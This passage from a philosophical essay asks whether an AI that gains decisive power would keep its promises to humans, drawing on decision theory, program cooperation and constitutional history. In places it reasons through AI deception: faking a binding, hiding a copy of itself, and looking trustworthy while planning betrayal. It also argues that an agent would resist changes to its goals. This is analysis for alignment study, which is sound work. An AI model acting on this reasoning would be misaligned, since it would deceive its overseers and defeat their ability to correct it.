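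| | Drink the toxin? | Keep the promise? | Is gaining power a reason to reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka | No | Only if the AI still has a reason to | Yes, if its reasons have gone |
| Gauthier | Yes | Yes, if it is better off than if it had never promised | No, if the promise was about what it would do with power |
| Bratman | No | Only if it would regret breaking it | Yes, if its new preference will last |
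| Holton | Doubtful | Yes, if it has good reason not to reopen the question | Not if the promise was meant to resist the temptations of power |

On Gauthier's view, gaining power doesn't release this AI from its promise, since it took that into account when it promised. Learning that it made a poor bargain doesn't release it either. Gauthier considers a buyer who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50. If the object was worth $100 to her, she still has to pay, because she did better by making the offer than by making none. Anyone known to back out of offers that later seem too generous would find it hard to buy anything. So on his view the AI must hand over its tenth even if people would have settled for a twentieth.

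But some discoveries would release the AI from its promise. Suppose it finds in old records that people could never have shut it down, so it would have had all 100 without promising anything. Keeping the promise would then leave it worse off than if it had never made one, so under Gauthier's test it may break its word. It may do so even though it was sincere when it promised and the people's only mistake was to overestimate their own power. A policy of keeping even unlucky promises might still bind the AI if it had gained enough from the policy through other promises, but none of those is likely to have been worth a tenth of the universe.

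Gauthier also thinks people can reasonably change their minds when their values and priorities change. The merchant has an excuse because she never expected to own the city, and the AI would have one too if having power changed what it wanted.

Bratman's condition gives much less support to the promise. The AI's preference for keeping everything will last, unlike the diner's preference for a second glass, which will have passed by morning. If the AI cares only about how much of the universe it has, it will never regret breaking the promise, and if it kept the promise, it would regret that for as long as it existed.

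The condition supports everyday honesty better if the merchant still has something to lose. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device with 1,001 settings, each delivering slightly more electric current than the one below. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up one, but he can never permanently go back. Each step seems worth taking, but taking them all will leave him in excruciating pain. Similarly, each of the merchant's lies might imperceptibly reduce her officials' willingness to tell her the truth, until after a thousand lies nobody tells her anything useful. She would then regret having abandoned her honesty.

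Even so, the merchant might not need to be honest all the time. In an objection described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that someone in Quinn's position only has to stop in good time, whether or not she planned where to stop. If they are right, the merchant could tell a few hundred lies and then stop. A fixed rule would be better only if she couldn't trust herself to stop.

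On Holton's account, the purpose of the resolution matters. If the merchant resolved to be honest in order to keep her customers, she isn't being too hasty if she reconsiders when she no longer needs them. But she might have resolved to be honest because she had watched other people rise to power and persuade themselves that ordinary rules no longer applied to them. The thought that she is now too powerful to need honesty would then be just what she had resolved to resist, and she would have good reason not to reopen the question. It would also matter whether she was right to expect power to distort her judgement, because if it didn't, refusing to reconsider would only keep her to an outdated plan.

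### Whether past plans can give present reasons

A more general objection applies to anyone who thinks that a past plan can count against a present preference. A person acts in the present, so it seems that her present point of view should decide what is rational for her. Hinchman (2017) treats this as the central difficulty in explaining how an intention can make it rational to follow through when one would drop the intention on reflection. Brian Hedden defends a strong form of the objection, *time-slice rationality*, on which what it is rational for someone to do now depends only on her present state of mind, and her earlier attitudes have no more authority over her than other people's do. On this view, the AI would not have to give its past promise any weight unless it now cares about it.

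The resolute chooser can reply that the sophisticated chooser does worse by his own standards at every moment. The traveller left in the desert at midnight is worse off that night and the next day than the one who went home and paid. A defender of the time-slice view can answer that this is bad luck rather than irrationality. Two prisoners can each choose rationally and both do badly as a result, and the same may be true of one person at two times.

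McClennen tried to close this gap by asking what would be a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self won't be around when the later one acts, so it can't respond if the later self breaks the bargain. The weak AI is in much the same position as the people it bargained with, because none of them can do anything to the powerful AI it becomes.

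Hinchman's solution is that someone who commits herself to a course of action expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story in which she is taking part. This might describe how a person keeps a vow, but it would be less dependable in an agent that could stop at any point to examine and edit the story.

A more direct reply is that the resolute chooser does have a present reason, because she now cares about carrying out her plans. Bratman's later work develops something like this. He suggests that people who plan their lives often also want to govern themselves over time, and value this for its own sake. Someone tempted to abandon a resolution can then have a present reason to keep it, since keeping it would be part of governing her own life. The same end can give her a reason to stick with a choice between options she can't compare. In Sartre's example, a young man must either stay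 with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. Neither option is better, but once he has chosen to stay, this end gives him a reason not to keep switching. Likewise, if a ruler could not compare the value of truthfulness with the good that lies would do, she might have a reason to remain honest once she had chosen honesty.

This reply fits the time-slice view, because the end is part of the agent's present state of mind. But an agent with this end no longer values its honesty only for the results, so Ground is false of it. Bratman also says that other ends can outweigh this one. If the AI cared about carrying out its own plans as much as about a twentieth of the universe, it would keep a promise that meant giving up a fiftieth and break the promise that meant giving up a tenth.

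## Choosing policies instead of acts, and promises to those who cannot read minds

A resolute chooser pays the driver because he planned to. Some decision theorists think the traveller should pay even if he never planned to. In their view, his decision at his front door still settles what the driver tried to predict in the desert. If they are right, a powerful agent could have a present reason to keep its word, even if its past plans had no special authority over it.

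### What else would be different if the traveller kept the money

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the best effects from now on. Nothing the traveller does at his front door can affect whether the driver picked him up, so he keeps the money. The test that compares T, J and C with G is causal in this sense, because all four are totals over the future.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an alternative in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent asks which output of its decision procedure would yield the best results, counting everything that depends on that procedure, including other people's accurate predictions. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If the driver has a good model of how the traveller reasons, her model and his reasoning match in the same way. When he imagines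 keeping the money, he should therefore also imagine that she foresaw it and left him in the desert.

The two theories also differ on what a woman should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against her exact psychological twin, who is in a separate room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent reasons that defecting will gain her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Functional agents expect to reach the same decision as each other, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

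A functional agent considers a correlation only when it depends on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose smoking didn't cause cancer, but a lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking. Refraining wouldn't remove the lesion, so a functional agent who enjoyed smoking would smoke. By the same reasoning, it matters why the merchant's customers trust her. Their trust depends on her decision procedure if they have worked out how she would think about cheating them, but not if they trust her because she comes from a village of honest people, however reliable that rule of thumb may be.

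In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses a policy, which lists what to do in every situation it might meet. It picks the policy that looks best before it knows which situation it is in, and sticks to it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose policies, though they think this changes the verdict only in some problems with several agents. For an agent of either kind, the premise Power can be false. The policy of paying got the traveller the ride, and that still counts in the policy's favour once the traveller is safely home.

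### What a causal agent would turn itself into

A causal agent that can rewrite itself has reason to become more like a functional one. Before the driver arrives, the traveller has reason to make himself into someone who will pay, because doing so gets him the ride. But rewriting himself can't change a judgement that someone has already made. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, causal decision theory recommends that an agent stop using the theory in future dilemmas but keep using it in any that have already begun.

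Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an encyclopedia entry on the agent that a causal agent would write to replace itself, uses Newcomb's problem as its example. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. A causal agent takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, and it usually gets only $1,000. But if it can write a new agent to face the problem later, it will write one that takes only the opaque box.

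Suppose the traveller rewrites himself on Monday. He will then pay a driver who reads his mind on Tuesday, but he has no reason to make himself pay one who read it on Sunday and has already sent a car. He also has no reason to make himself pay Tuesday's driver if she relies on a copy of his mind from Sunday, because his new character can't affect her judgement. The rewritten agent therefore honours a commitment only if the rewrite could affect how other people respond to it.

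A merchant who chose causally and rewrote herself at the start of her career might therefore keep some promises even after taking over the city. If she rewrote herself only after taking over, she would have no reason to make herself keep any of the promises she had made before the rewrite. An AI would be in this second position if its developers examined it, struck a deal with it and released it before it could change itself.

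### How well the driver has to read

So far the driver has read the traveller perfectly. Suppose instead that she judges him correctly with probability *a*, and takes him home if she thinks he will pay. As before, the ride is worth 1,000 to him and the reward is 100. If his policy is to pay, he gets the ride with probability *a* and ends up with 900, so he can expect 900*a*. If his policy is not to pay, he gets the ride only when she is wrong about him, so he can expect 1,000(1 − *a*). Paying is the better policy if

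900*a* > 1,000(1 − *a*),

which is true when *a* is more than 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53. The driver would be right half the time if she tossed a coin, so she needs to be only slightly better than that. At an accuracy of 0.6, paying is worth 540 and not paying 400.

If an agent promises a share *s* of what it stands to gain, keeping the promise is the better policy only if the other party can predict whether it will do so with accuracy *a* greater than 1/(2 − *s*). The required accuracy rises with the share promised.

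| Share promised | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| A thousandth | 50.03% |
| A tenth | 52.6% |
| A half | 66.7% |
| Nine tenths | 90.9% |

If the driver can't tell payers from non-payers at all, this reason for paying disappears. Whether she takes everyone, takes no one or tosses a coin, her choice doesn't depend on his policy, so paying gains him nothing and costs him 100 whenever he gets a ride.

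An agent can also have different policies for different people. Suppose one driver in five reads the traveller's intentions perfectly, the rest toss a coin to decide whether to take him, and he can find out once home which kind he met. He can expect 540 if he pays every driver who takes him and 400 if he pays none. He does best, with an expected 580, if he pays only the perfect readers, because the others would have taken him just as often anyway. He should pay everyone only if he can't tell which drivers were readers, and an agent with decisive power could probably find out.

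Choosing by policy therefore doesn't make an agent honest with everyone. If the merchant's customers would have trusted her just as much whether or not she would stay honest once she owned the city, their trust gives her no reason to be honest with them now.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can in principle read each other far better than people can. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play the game once, each with access to the other's source code. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because the program will defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs try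 this, neither ever finishes.

A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the mathematics it uses is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Both cooperating and both defecting seem equally consistent.

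Two copies of FairBot do cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If it has a proof, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

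The result also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for FairBots that search only for proofs within a length limit, if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates it as an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

FairBot gives its opponent a reason to be a program that provably cooperates. A driver who could work out what the traveller would do once home would give him the same kind of reason to pay. With a promise, it matters most whether the person who has to act first can read the mind of the one who made it. An AI's ability to read people perfectly would not by itself give it a reason to keep its promises to them.

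Barasz and his co-authors prefer another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. They compare that last program to a cold virus that could mutate and make you much sicker, but doesn't. Nobody thinks you should repay the virus by infecting your friends. People who would release any AI that made the right promises would be in the same position as the virus, because they would cooperate whether or not the AI meant to keep those promises.

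Barasz and colleagues say that their result has no direct implications for humans, who can read each other only in a way slightly like reading source code. MIRI, which hosted the workshop that produced the result, thinks that humans can't read an AI well enough to hold it to a promise either. Two superintelligences might be able to read each other that well, or they might jointly build a third that both trusted and gradually hand over power to it. MIRI doubts that theorem-proving software could read an AI for humans, because nobody knows of a theorem that could be proved about an AI acting in an unfamiliar world and would show that the AI will be good for people.

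On the figures above, people would need only 53% accuracy in predicting whether an AI would keep a promise of a tenth of the universe to give it reason to do so. Even that could be hard, because they would have to predict what the AI would decide after it had become far more intelligent, and an AI that planned to break its promise would try to look like one that planned to keep it. If it always succeeded, people would do no better than chance. MIRI's conclusion could therefore change if people became much better at understanding AI systems.

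### Whether an honest agent needs a mind-reader

In the online essay *Honorable AI*, Kaarel argues that an agent's own honesty could replace the driver's skill. Kaarel imagines an AI of roughly human intelligence that could quickly become powerful enough to take over the world. People truthfully explain their situation to it and offer it half the universe. In return, it must stop all attempts to build other such AIs for a thousand years and otherwise disturb human life as little as possible. If it promises, they stop restraining it.

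Kaarel supposes that this AI has two traits. First, it never lies, and it never makes itself forget or misunderstand something so that it can sincerely say something false. Second, it can commit itself to anything it could do by turning itself into an agent that will do it, and it can tell whether the change has worked. When people ask whether it will keep the deal, it can't falsely say yes, and if it truthfully says no, it loses half the universe. So it makes itself into an agent that will keep the deal, says yes, and later keeps it. People therefore need to find an AI that is honest with them while it is still about as intelligent as they are, but they don't need to read the mind of a superintelligence.

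Kaarel thinks such honesty could arise naturally, because agents that lie to each other about what they would do can't think and plan together. An AI might also want to be able to say truthfully that it deals honourably even with those who can't read its mind, since it would then receive more offers. In Kaarel's version of the desert case, the driver listens from far away through a sensitive microphone while the traveller talks to himself about what he would do. People might similarly read what AIs write to each other when the AIs don't know anyone else is reading.

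A rule of keeping every promise would be dangerous, because a kidnapper could force the agent to promise him half its income for life. Kaarel therefore thinks the agent should consider which policy it would have wanted to announce beforehand, and should refuse unfair bargains.

The commenter TsviBT replies that this kind of honour may be natural only for minds with quite limited abilities, since a more capable agent would gain more by being honest only with those who can tell whether it is honest. TsviBT would generally keep promises to other people, but out of care for them rather than because of decision theory. After making a promise to aliens who eat babies, TsviBT might instead act as if committed to it, become more intelligent, and then check whether it was really worth keeping.

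In later messages, TsviBT considers an agent that has promised to leave a solar system to an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Suppose the agent matures and realises that taking the solar system back would not undo the deal that got it the rest of the universe, and that no reasonable agent would hold the betrayal against it. TsviBT asks whether it would still keep its word. Kaarel answers that a person can commit to something by remaking part of themselves to care about it, as people do when they commit to becoming a circus artist or taking over the family business. TsviBT thinks this kind of commitment is beautiful but mostly human, and that a more competent agent could make credible commitments without it. If Kaarel's AI did remake itself like this, Ground would be false of it afterwards.

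The agent's first realisation is less decisive than it looks. If the young AI was honest and could predict its mature decision, it would have said no at the start if it was going to betray people, and they would not have released it. The accuracy *a* is now how well the AI predicts its own later decision. If the promise is for half the universe, *a* has to be above two thirds for keeping it to be the better policy. At 90%, keeping the promise is worth 45 out of 100 and breaking it 10, but at 60% keeping it is worth only 30 and breaking it 40. An AI that is about to change enormously may not be able to predict itself that well. Kaarel suggests that it could promise not to become much more intelligent until it has finished its task, which would make its later decisions easier to foresee.

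The second realisation is harder to answer. The paperclip-maker would resent the betrayal, so the answer depends on whose opinion counts as reasonable. An AI with very different values might think of humans the way TsviBT thinks of the aliens who eat babies.

Kaarel has doubts too, and can't name anyone who would be more than 90% likely to make such a promise to aliens and keep it. Kaarel also expects that AIs trained to act honourably on tests would overwhelmingly fail to when it mattered. The argument makes a lasting promise to weaker beings look possible, but gives little reason to expect one from any particular AI.

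### Objections to choosing by policy

The most common complaint about these theories is that they recommend acts that no longer benefit the agent when she performs them. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a functional agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million in the other box. Most people think she should take both boxes, although her choice has the same structure as the traveller's.

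Blackmail makes the complaint stronger. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of those who would refuse. Someone with a policy of paying always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000, while a policy of refusing loses $900 on average. So a functional agent refuses, even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She then loses $999,000 more than if she had paid, much as Parfit's threat-ignorer dies because she won't give up a coconut.

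*Functional Decision Theory* replies that before any letter arrived, she would gladly have bound herself to refuse, and that it is easier to act as if she had. It adds that a theory is a poor account of rational choice if, by its own standards, people should abandon it as soon as they can. Parfit would call her refusal rational irrationality, and some causal theorists accept that what is rational can change over time. The functional agent doesn't want to change her mind when the letter comes, because she associates paying with being a more tempting target. Her attitude is therefore stable, but this reason won't persuade someone who doesn't already compare her options as she does.

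The causal theorist can also deny that the traveller abandons a good plan. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proves that if a plan has the best expected effects, given that the agent will follow it, then continuing with it will also have the best expected effects later. The traveller's plan to pay doesn't meet this condition. Given that he will pay, and that the driver has seen this, he would do better by keeping the money. So the plan was never a good one by the standards of causal decision theory. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the traveller is still left in the desert unless he can change himself so that he will pay.

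Another objection is that causal agents do badly only because these stories reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind, whatever their reason. They admit that they can't yet define a fair problem precisely. They also have no general method for working out what would change if a decision procedure had reached another conclusion, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. This is a practical problem for the merchant, whose customers trusted her partly because they understood how she thought and partly because she had a kind face. Only the first reason depends on her decision procedure, so if she wanted to start lying, she could easily persuade herself that they trusted her mostly for her face.

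The result can also depend on when the agent chooses its policy. Suppose two AIs that can read each other's reasoning are competing for decisive power, and each has an even chance of winning. Both would rather be sure of getting half the universe than have an even chance of getting all of it. Before the contest, the best policy for each is to share if it wins, provided the other would do the same. An AI that uses causal decision theory would share if it had rewritten itself beforehand to follow this policy. If it first considered the matter after winning, it would keep everything, because nothing it did then could affect what its rival would have done.

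An updateless AI would share in either case, because it would choose its policy as if it didn't yet know who had won. But it also has to decide how much else to disregard. If it set aside even its knowledge of its own goals, it might have to serve goals it could have had but doesn't. It could choose by the beliefs it started with, but those came from its training and may have been badly wrong. If it instead chose by the beliefs it held the day after its victory, it would have no reason to keep any promise it made before then.

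## Precommitment when the bound agent can undo it

An agent that doubts its later choices can use *precommitment*, also called a Ulysses contract, which means acting now to make a later choice impossible or less attractive. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged to be freed. If the merchant could bind herself to honesty in this way, she might one day want to drop it and be unable to, and the premise Ability would be false of her. But the ropes held Ulysses because he couldn't untie them himself, and an agent with decisive power could perhaps undo whatever it had used to bind itself.

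### How people bind themselves, and why

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people manage themselves much as they would manage someone else. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he describes sleepers who put the alarm clock across the room, and savers who accept lower interest on a "Christmas" account because the bank makes it slightly harder to spend the money early. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), the social theorist Jon Elster gives the usual reasons for such measures: people want protection against passion, changes in what they want, and inconsistency over time. They remove options, make them less attractive, delay them, or keep themselves from learning about them, as the merchant does if she forgets why she became honest.

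A delay works against a craving that will soon pass, but the merchant's reason to lie would last for the rest of her life. Four kinds of device might keep her honest.

| Device | Everyday example | How a much more powerful agent could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | A dieter has her jaws wired shut | Restore the option |
| Raising its cost | A dieter makes a bet about her weight | Pay up |
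| Handing control to others | A smoker lets a friend police his cigarettes | Overrule the friend |
| Changing one's own preferences | A nervous speaker takes a tranquilliser | Change them back, if it still wanted to |

According to Verbeek (2007), Elster doubts that anyone can choose against their own preferences, so he thinks Ulysses needs a device to get home. A resolute chooser would sail past the Sirens without one.

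The merchant has no obvious reason to want a commitment device. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) contrasts two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch a late film. One makes sure there is a television in the room, and the other asks for a room without one. Only the second is in conflict with a later self. The merchant is more like the first, because she wants profit both when she is poor and when she owns the city. When she is young, she has no objection to the profitable lies she would tell later, unless she expects power to impair her judgement.

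She might still bind herself in order to influence how other people treat her. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. A general who burns the bridge behind his army to show the enemy that his army won't retreat is acting strategically, whereas Ulysses bound himself only to control his own behavior. Schelling points out that a promise gives the promiser influence only if other people believe she will have to keep it, so a strategic binding has to be visible as well as strong.

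Handing control to others also requires them to decide which version of the agent to trust, a problem Pelc (2026) discusses in *Ulysses Unbound* through Ulysses and his shipmates. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, against his pleas, while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Schelling first thought this an easy case, but he came to think that he couldn't weigh an hour of such pain against a life and was merely siding with the Ahab who wanted to live. The merchant's helpers would have even less evidence for deciding which version of her to trust, because she wouldn't be drunk, half asleep or in pain when she asked them to release her. They would have their own reasons to refuse, since her lies might harm them, but they could enforce their refusal only if they were stronger than she was.

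### What undoing a binding has to cost

A binding holds only if, at every later time, the agent would lose more than it would gain by undoing it. In the test for keeping an honesty disposition, the gain from dropping it is G − T − J, before subtracting C, the loss from making the change. C includes whatever the agent would lose by breaking a binding. So C has to exceed G − T − J when the agent binds itself and at every later time.

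Suppose an agent installs a binding that carries a penalty of 200 for undoing it, and this penalty halves each time the agent's power doubles. As the agent becomes more powerful, J stays at 30, while the agent needs trust less and has more lies it could benefit from telling.

| Power | T | G | Gain from undoing (G − T − J) | C | Does the binding hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | −90 | 200 | Yes, but the agent doesn't need it |
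| 2 | 60 | 45 | −45 | 100 | Yes, but the agent doesn't need it |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 50 | Yes, but the agent doesn't need it |
| 8 | 10 | 55 | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| 16 | 5 | 60 | 25 | 12.5 | No |

The binding has no effect while it is strongest, because the agent would be honest anyway. It later keeps the agent honest for one doubling, then fails. If the gain from undoing the binding stayed at 25, one a thousand times as hard to break would last only nine doublings longer.

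The agent could use its new power to strengthen its precommitment to honesty, as Ulysses's crew added rope to his bonds. But by the time its power reaches 8, it already wants the precommitment gone, so it would have to strengthen it earlier, while it still had no wish to lie.

C is also the difficulty of the easiest way out of the commitment, which the binding may not block. For example, a merchant who could not bring herself to lie could hire a spokesman to lie for her.

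An agent may be unable to change its disposition for years and then gain the ability as it grows more powerful. Showing that a weak agent can't do it therefore doesn't refute the premise that a powerful one can. For the commitment to last, it would have to get no easier to undo as the agent grows, or leave the agent with nothing to gain by undoing it.

### Hobbes's sovereign and promises to oneself

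Hobbes thought that nobody can bind himself by his own authority. In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Civil Laws*, he argues that a sovereign isn't subject to the laws he makes, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." Schelling notes that American law similarly doesn't let a person contract with himself, since whoever receives a promise can release the one who made it. Dr Jekyll can ask an institution to lock him up for his own good, but it has to let him out when Mr Hyde asks to leave. Someone who wants discipline can bind himself by joining the army, which has its own interest in holding him to the contract.

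Philosophers have recently revived the question by asking whether people can owe something to themselves. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes G. A. Cohen's answer to Hobbes, that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it. Connie Rosati says the same of promises to oneself. You have to keep a promise to a friend who could release you at any moment but hasn't, and she thinks this is also true when you made the promise to yourself.

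Muñoz agrees, but argues that such a duty gives you no reason to do what it requires. A sovereign who can repeal a law against littering has a reason not to litter *while the law stands*, but he can satisfy that reason just as well by repealing the law first. On this view, a merchant who has promised herself never to lie has a reason not to lie before she releases herself from the promise, and she can easily release herself whenever she likes.

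Schaab replies in *Binding Oneself* that release may be harder than that. He considers a philosopher who has a paper to write but also loves video games. If he owes it to himself *as a philosopher* to work on the paper, then only the philosopher in him can waive the duty, and wanting to play a game gives the philosopher no reason to waive it. Schaab also cites Yuliya Kanygina, who argues that self-release has to be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives her example of Linda, a diabetic who craves cake and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do, but whose weak-willed excuse doesn't release her from what she owes herself.

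Kanygina's condition would stop the merchant from releasing herself in a moment of greed at the counter, but not after a calm review in which she considered everything and endorsed the result. The argument for discarding honesty supposes that she would release herself after such a review. Schaab's condition is stricter, since as a trader she couldn't waive what she owes herself as an honest citizen. But an agent that can rewrite itself could remove its identity as an honest citizen. Even a binding duty will stop a consequentialist only if breaking it makes the outcome worse.

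### How the English Crown became a better borrower

A ruler who wants to borrow money faces the merchant's problem. Lenders know that once he has the money, he may be strong enough to keep it. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) describes how badly the Stuart kings of England dealt with this. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After a year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, then stopped paying interest too. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and repaid nothing until 1628.

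A king who will need to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this reason is often not enough. A king fighting for survival cares little about future loans. Other kings defaulted when they found someone else to borrow from. Once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, T had fallen, and Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews.

After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament controlled new taxes and could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament had also helped remove two kings within living memory, so its threats were credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

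Sussman and Yafeh dispute the second part of this evidence in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper with the same main title. They find that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt stayed high for decades after 1688, and even increased. If this is right, lenders took a long time to trust the new arrangement. They still lent far more than before, perhaps partly because Parliament now set aside particular taxes to pay them.

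Elster came to doubt that constitutions work like Ulysses contracts. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalls his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, remarking that political actors only ever try to tie other people's hands. Elster thinks this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and he points out that even Ulysses put wax in other people's ears. The English case of 1688 fits Seip's remark fairly well. Parliament's leaders bound the king, and William III accepted the terms partly because they brought him the money for a war with France.

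*Parchment and Politics*, an article on constitutional law, asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, and why a popular president would obey limits that stand in his way. In the second part of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster takes an example from Spinoza about Persian kings, who could not repeal their own laws. Spinoza cites the biblical story in which King Darius wants to save Daniel from the lions but gives way when his officials remind him that no royal decree can be changed. The officials held Darius to his decree, and he would have saved Daniel if he could have ignored them.

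Nobody can hold an agent with decisive power to its word. If a parliament could remove it, or a court could make it pay, its power would not be decisive. An agent can therefore use the English method only if it stops short of decisive power and leaves others strong enough to enforce its promises. Otherwise it needs a way to bind itself that doesn't depend on others.

### Bindings that might outlast power

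An agent has a strategic reason to install such a binding only while it still needs something from other people, and by then it must be capable of building one that will last. Even then, it would prefer a convincing fake. Suppose again that an AI has promised people a tenth of the universe, and that they will shut it down if they notice that its binding is fake. As with the traveller's hidden tendency to stop being trustworthy, the fake is the better choice unless the chance of people noticing it is more than 10%.

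The agent could build a successor that doesn't want to undo the binding, and then shut itself down. The simplest way would be to make honesty one of the successor's final goals. Schelling mentions lobotomy and castration as ways of permanently changing what a person wants, and building a successor would be a more precise version. The binding could then hold even if C were zero, because the successor would see nothing to gain by removing it. But the successor would never tell the lies that the builder would consider worthwhile, so the builder would want something in return.

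Weaker parties would find this very hard to verify. They would have to predict what the successor would want once it was far more capable, and establish that the builder had not hidden a copy of itself. The successor would presumably build successors of its own. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the trait on intact, the chance that it survived a hundred generations would be about 37%.

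The agent might instead divide itself into parts that check each other. North and Weingast explain that Parliament did not simply repeat the Crown's abuses after 1688, partly because spending public money for private benefit now required the cooperation of Crown, Parliament and courts. An agent could similarly require three of its parts to agree before its honesty could be altered. Suppose each part has a 10% chance of deciding to discard honesty. The chance that all three agree to discard it is 0.1% if they decide independently, but still about 10% if they share the same goal and information, because they will then probably decide alike.

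So the parts need different goals, which is a disadvantage for the agent that sets up the arrangement. It might accept this disadvantage as protection against its own mistakes, even without a deal to win. But parts with different goals can bargain. If dropping honesty would gain 25 in total, the part that wants to drop it could offer the others a share. One part might also overpower the rest, with nobody outside to stop it. People could best verify such a division if they built or controlled one of the parts. But if that part could block the others, people would still have power over the agent.

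Irreversible physical acts are easier to check. In 1641 the English destroyed the administrative machinery through which the Crown had interfered with property. North and Weingast say that its absence later restrained Parliament as well as the king, because many interests would have opposed any attempt to rebuild it. An agent with decisive power would face no such opposition and could rebuild almost anything, but it could not recover lost information. Seneca says that Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, burned letters that would have shown him who had sided with his enemy. If nobody had kept copies, no amount of power would have let him read them afterwards.

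An agent can also keep a promise in advance by irrevocably handing over what it promised. If the AI sent people's share away on spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light, it could not catch the spacecraft later, however powerful it became. People could watch the launch, but they would have to make sure the cargo was real and nothing on board still obeyed the AI. The AI would agree to this if it needed their permission to grow and they would accept nothing less. However, if the promised share is a tenth of the universe, the AI may not have that much to send until after it has grown.

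This method suits promises much better than truthfulness. A promised payment can be completed, but an agent has new opportunities to lie every day. The merchant could publish all her accounts while she still had rivals to copy and keep them. That would make it harder to lie about those years, but it would not stop her from lying about what she did next.

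## Protected final goals and revisable policies

An agent that valued honesty for its own sake would not need outside constraints to stay honest. According to a well-known argument about AI, it would even try to stop others from changing its final goals. That argument does not apply to a policy the agent adopted only because it was useful. Whether the merchant stays honest after she gains power may therefore depend on whether honesty has become one of her final goals.

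### Why an agent would protect its final goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to keep them. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain it with an agent that wants only paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead:

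1. The agent needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It hasn't changed yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
2. If it keeps its goal, it will go on making paperclips.
3. If it switches, it will make thumbtacks, and there will be fewer paperclips.
4. By its present standard the switch would be a mistake, so it has a reason not to switch and to stop anyone else from changing it.

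The agent doesn't have to think paperclips are a worthy goal. An agent that wanted thumbtacks would refuse to switch to paperclips for the same reason. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a strong version of the argument, in which the agent cares only about maximising its utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Such an agent will never choose an action that it can predict will alter this function.

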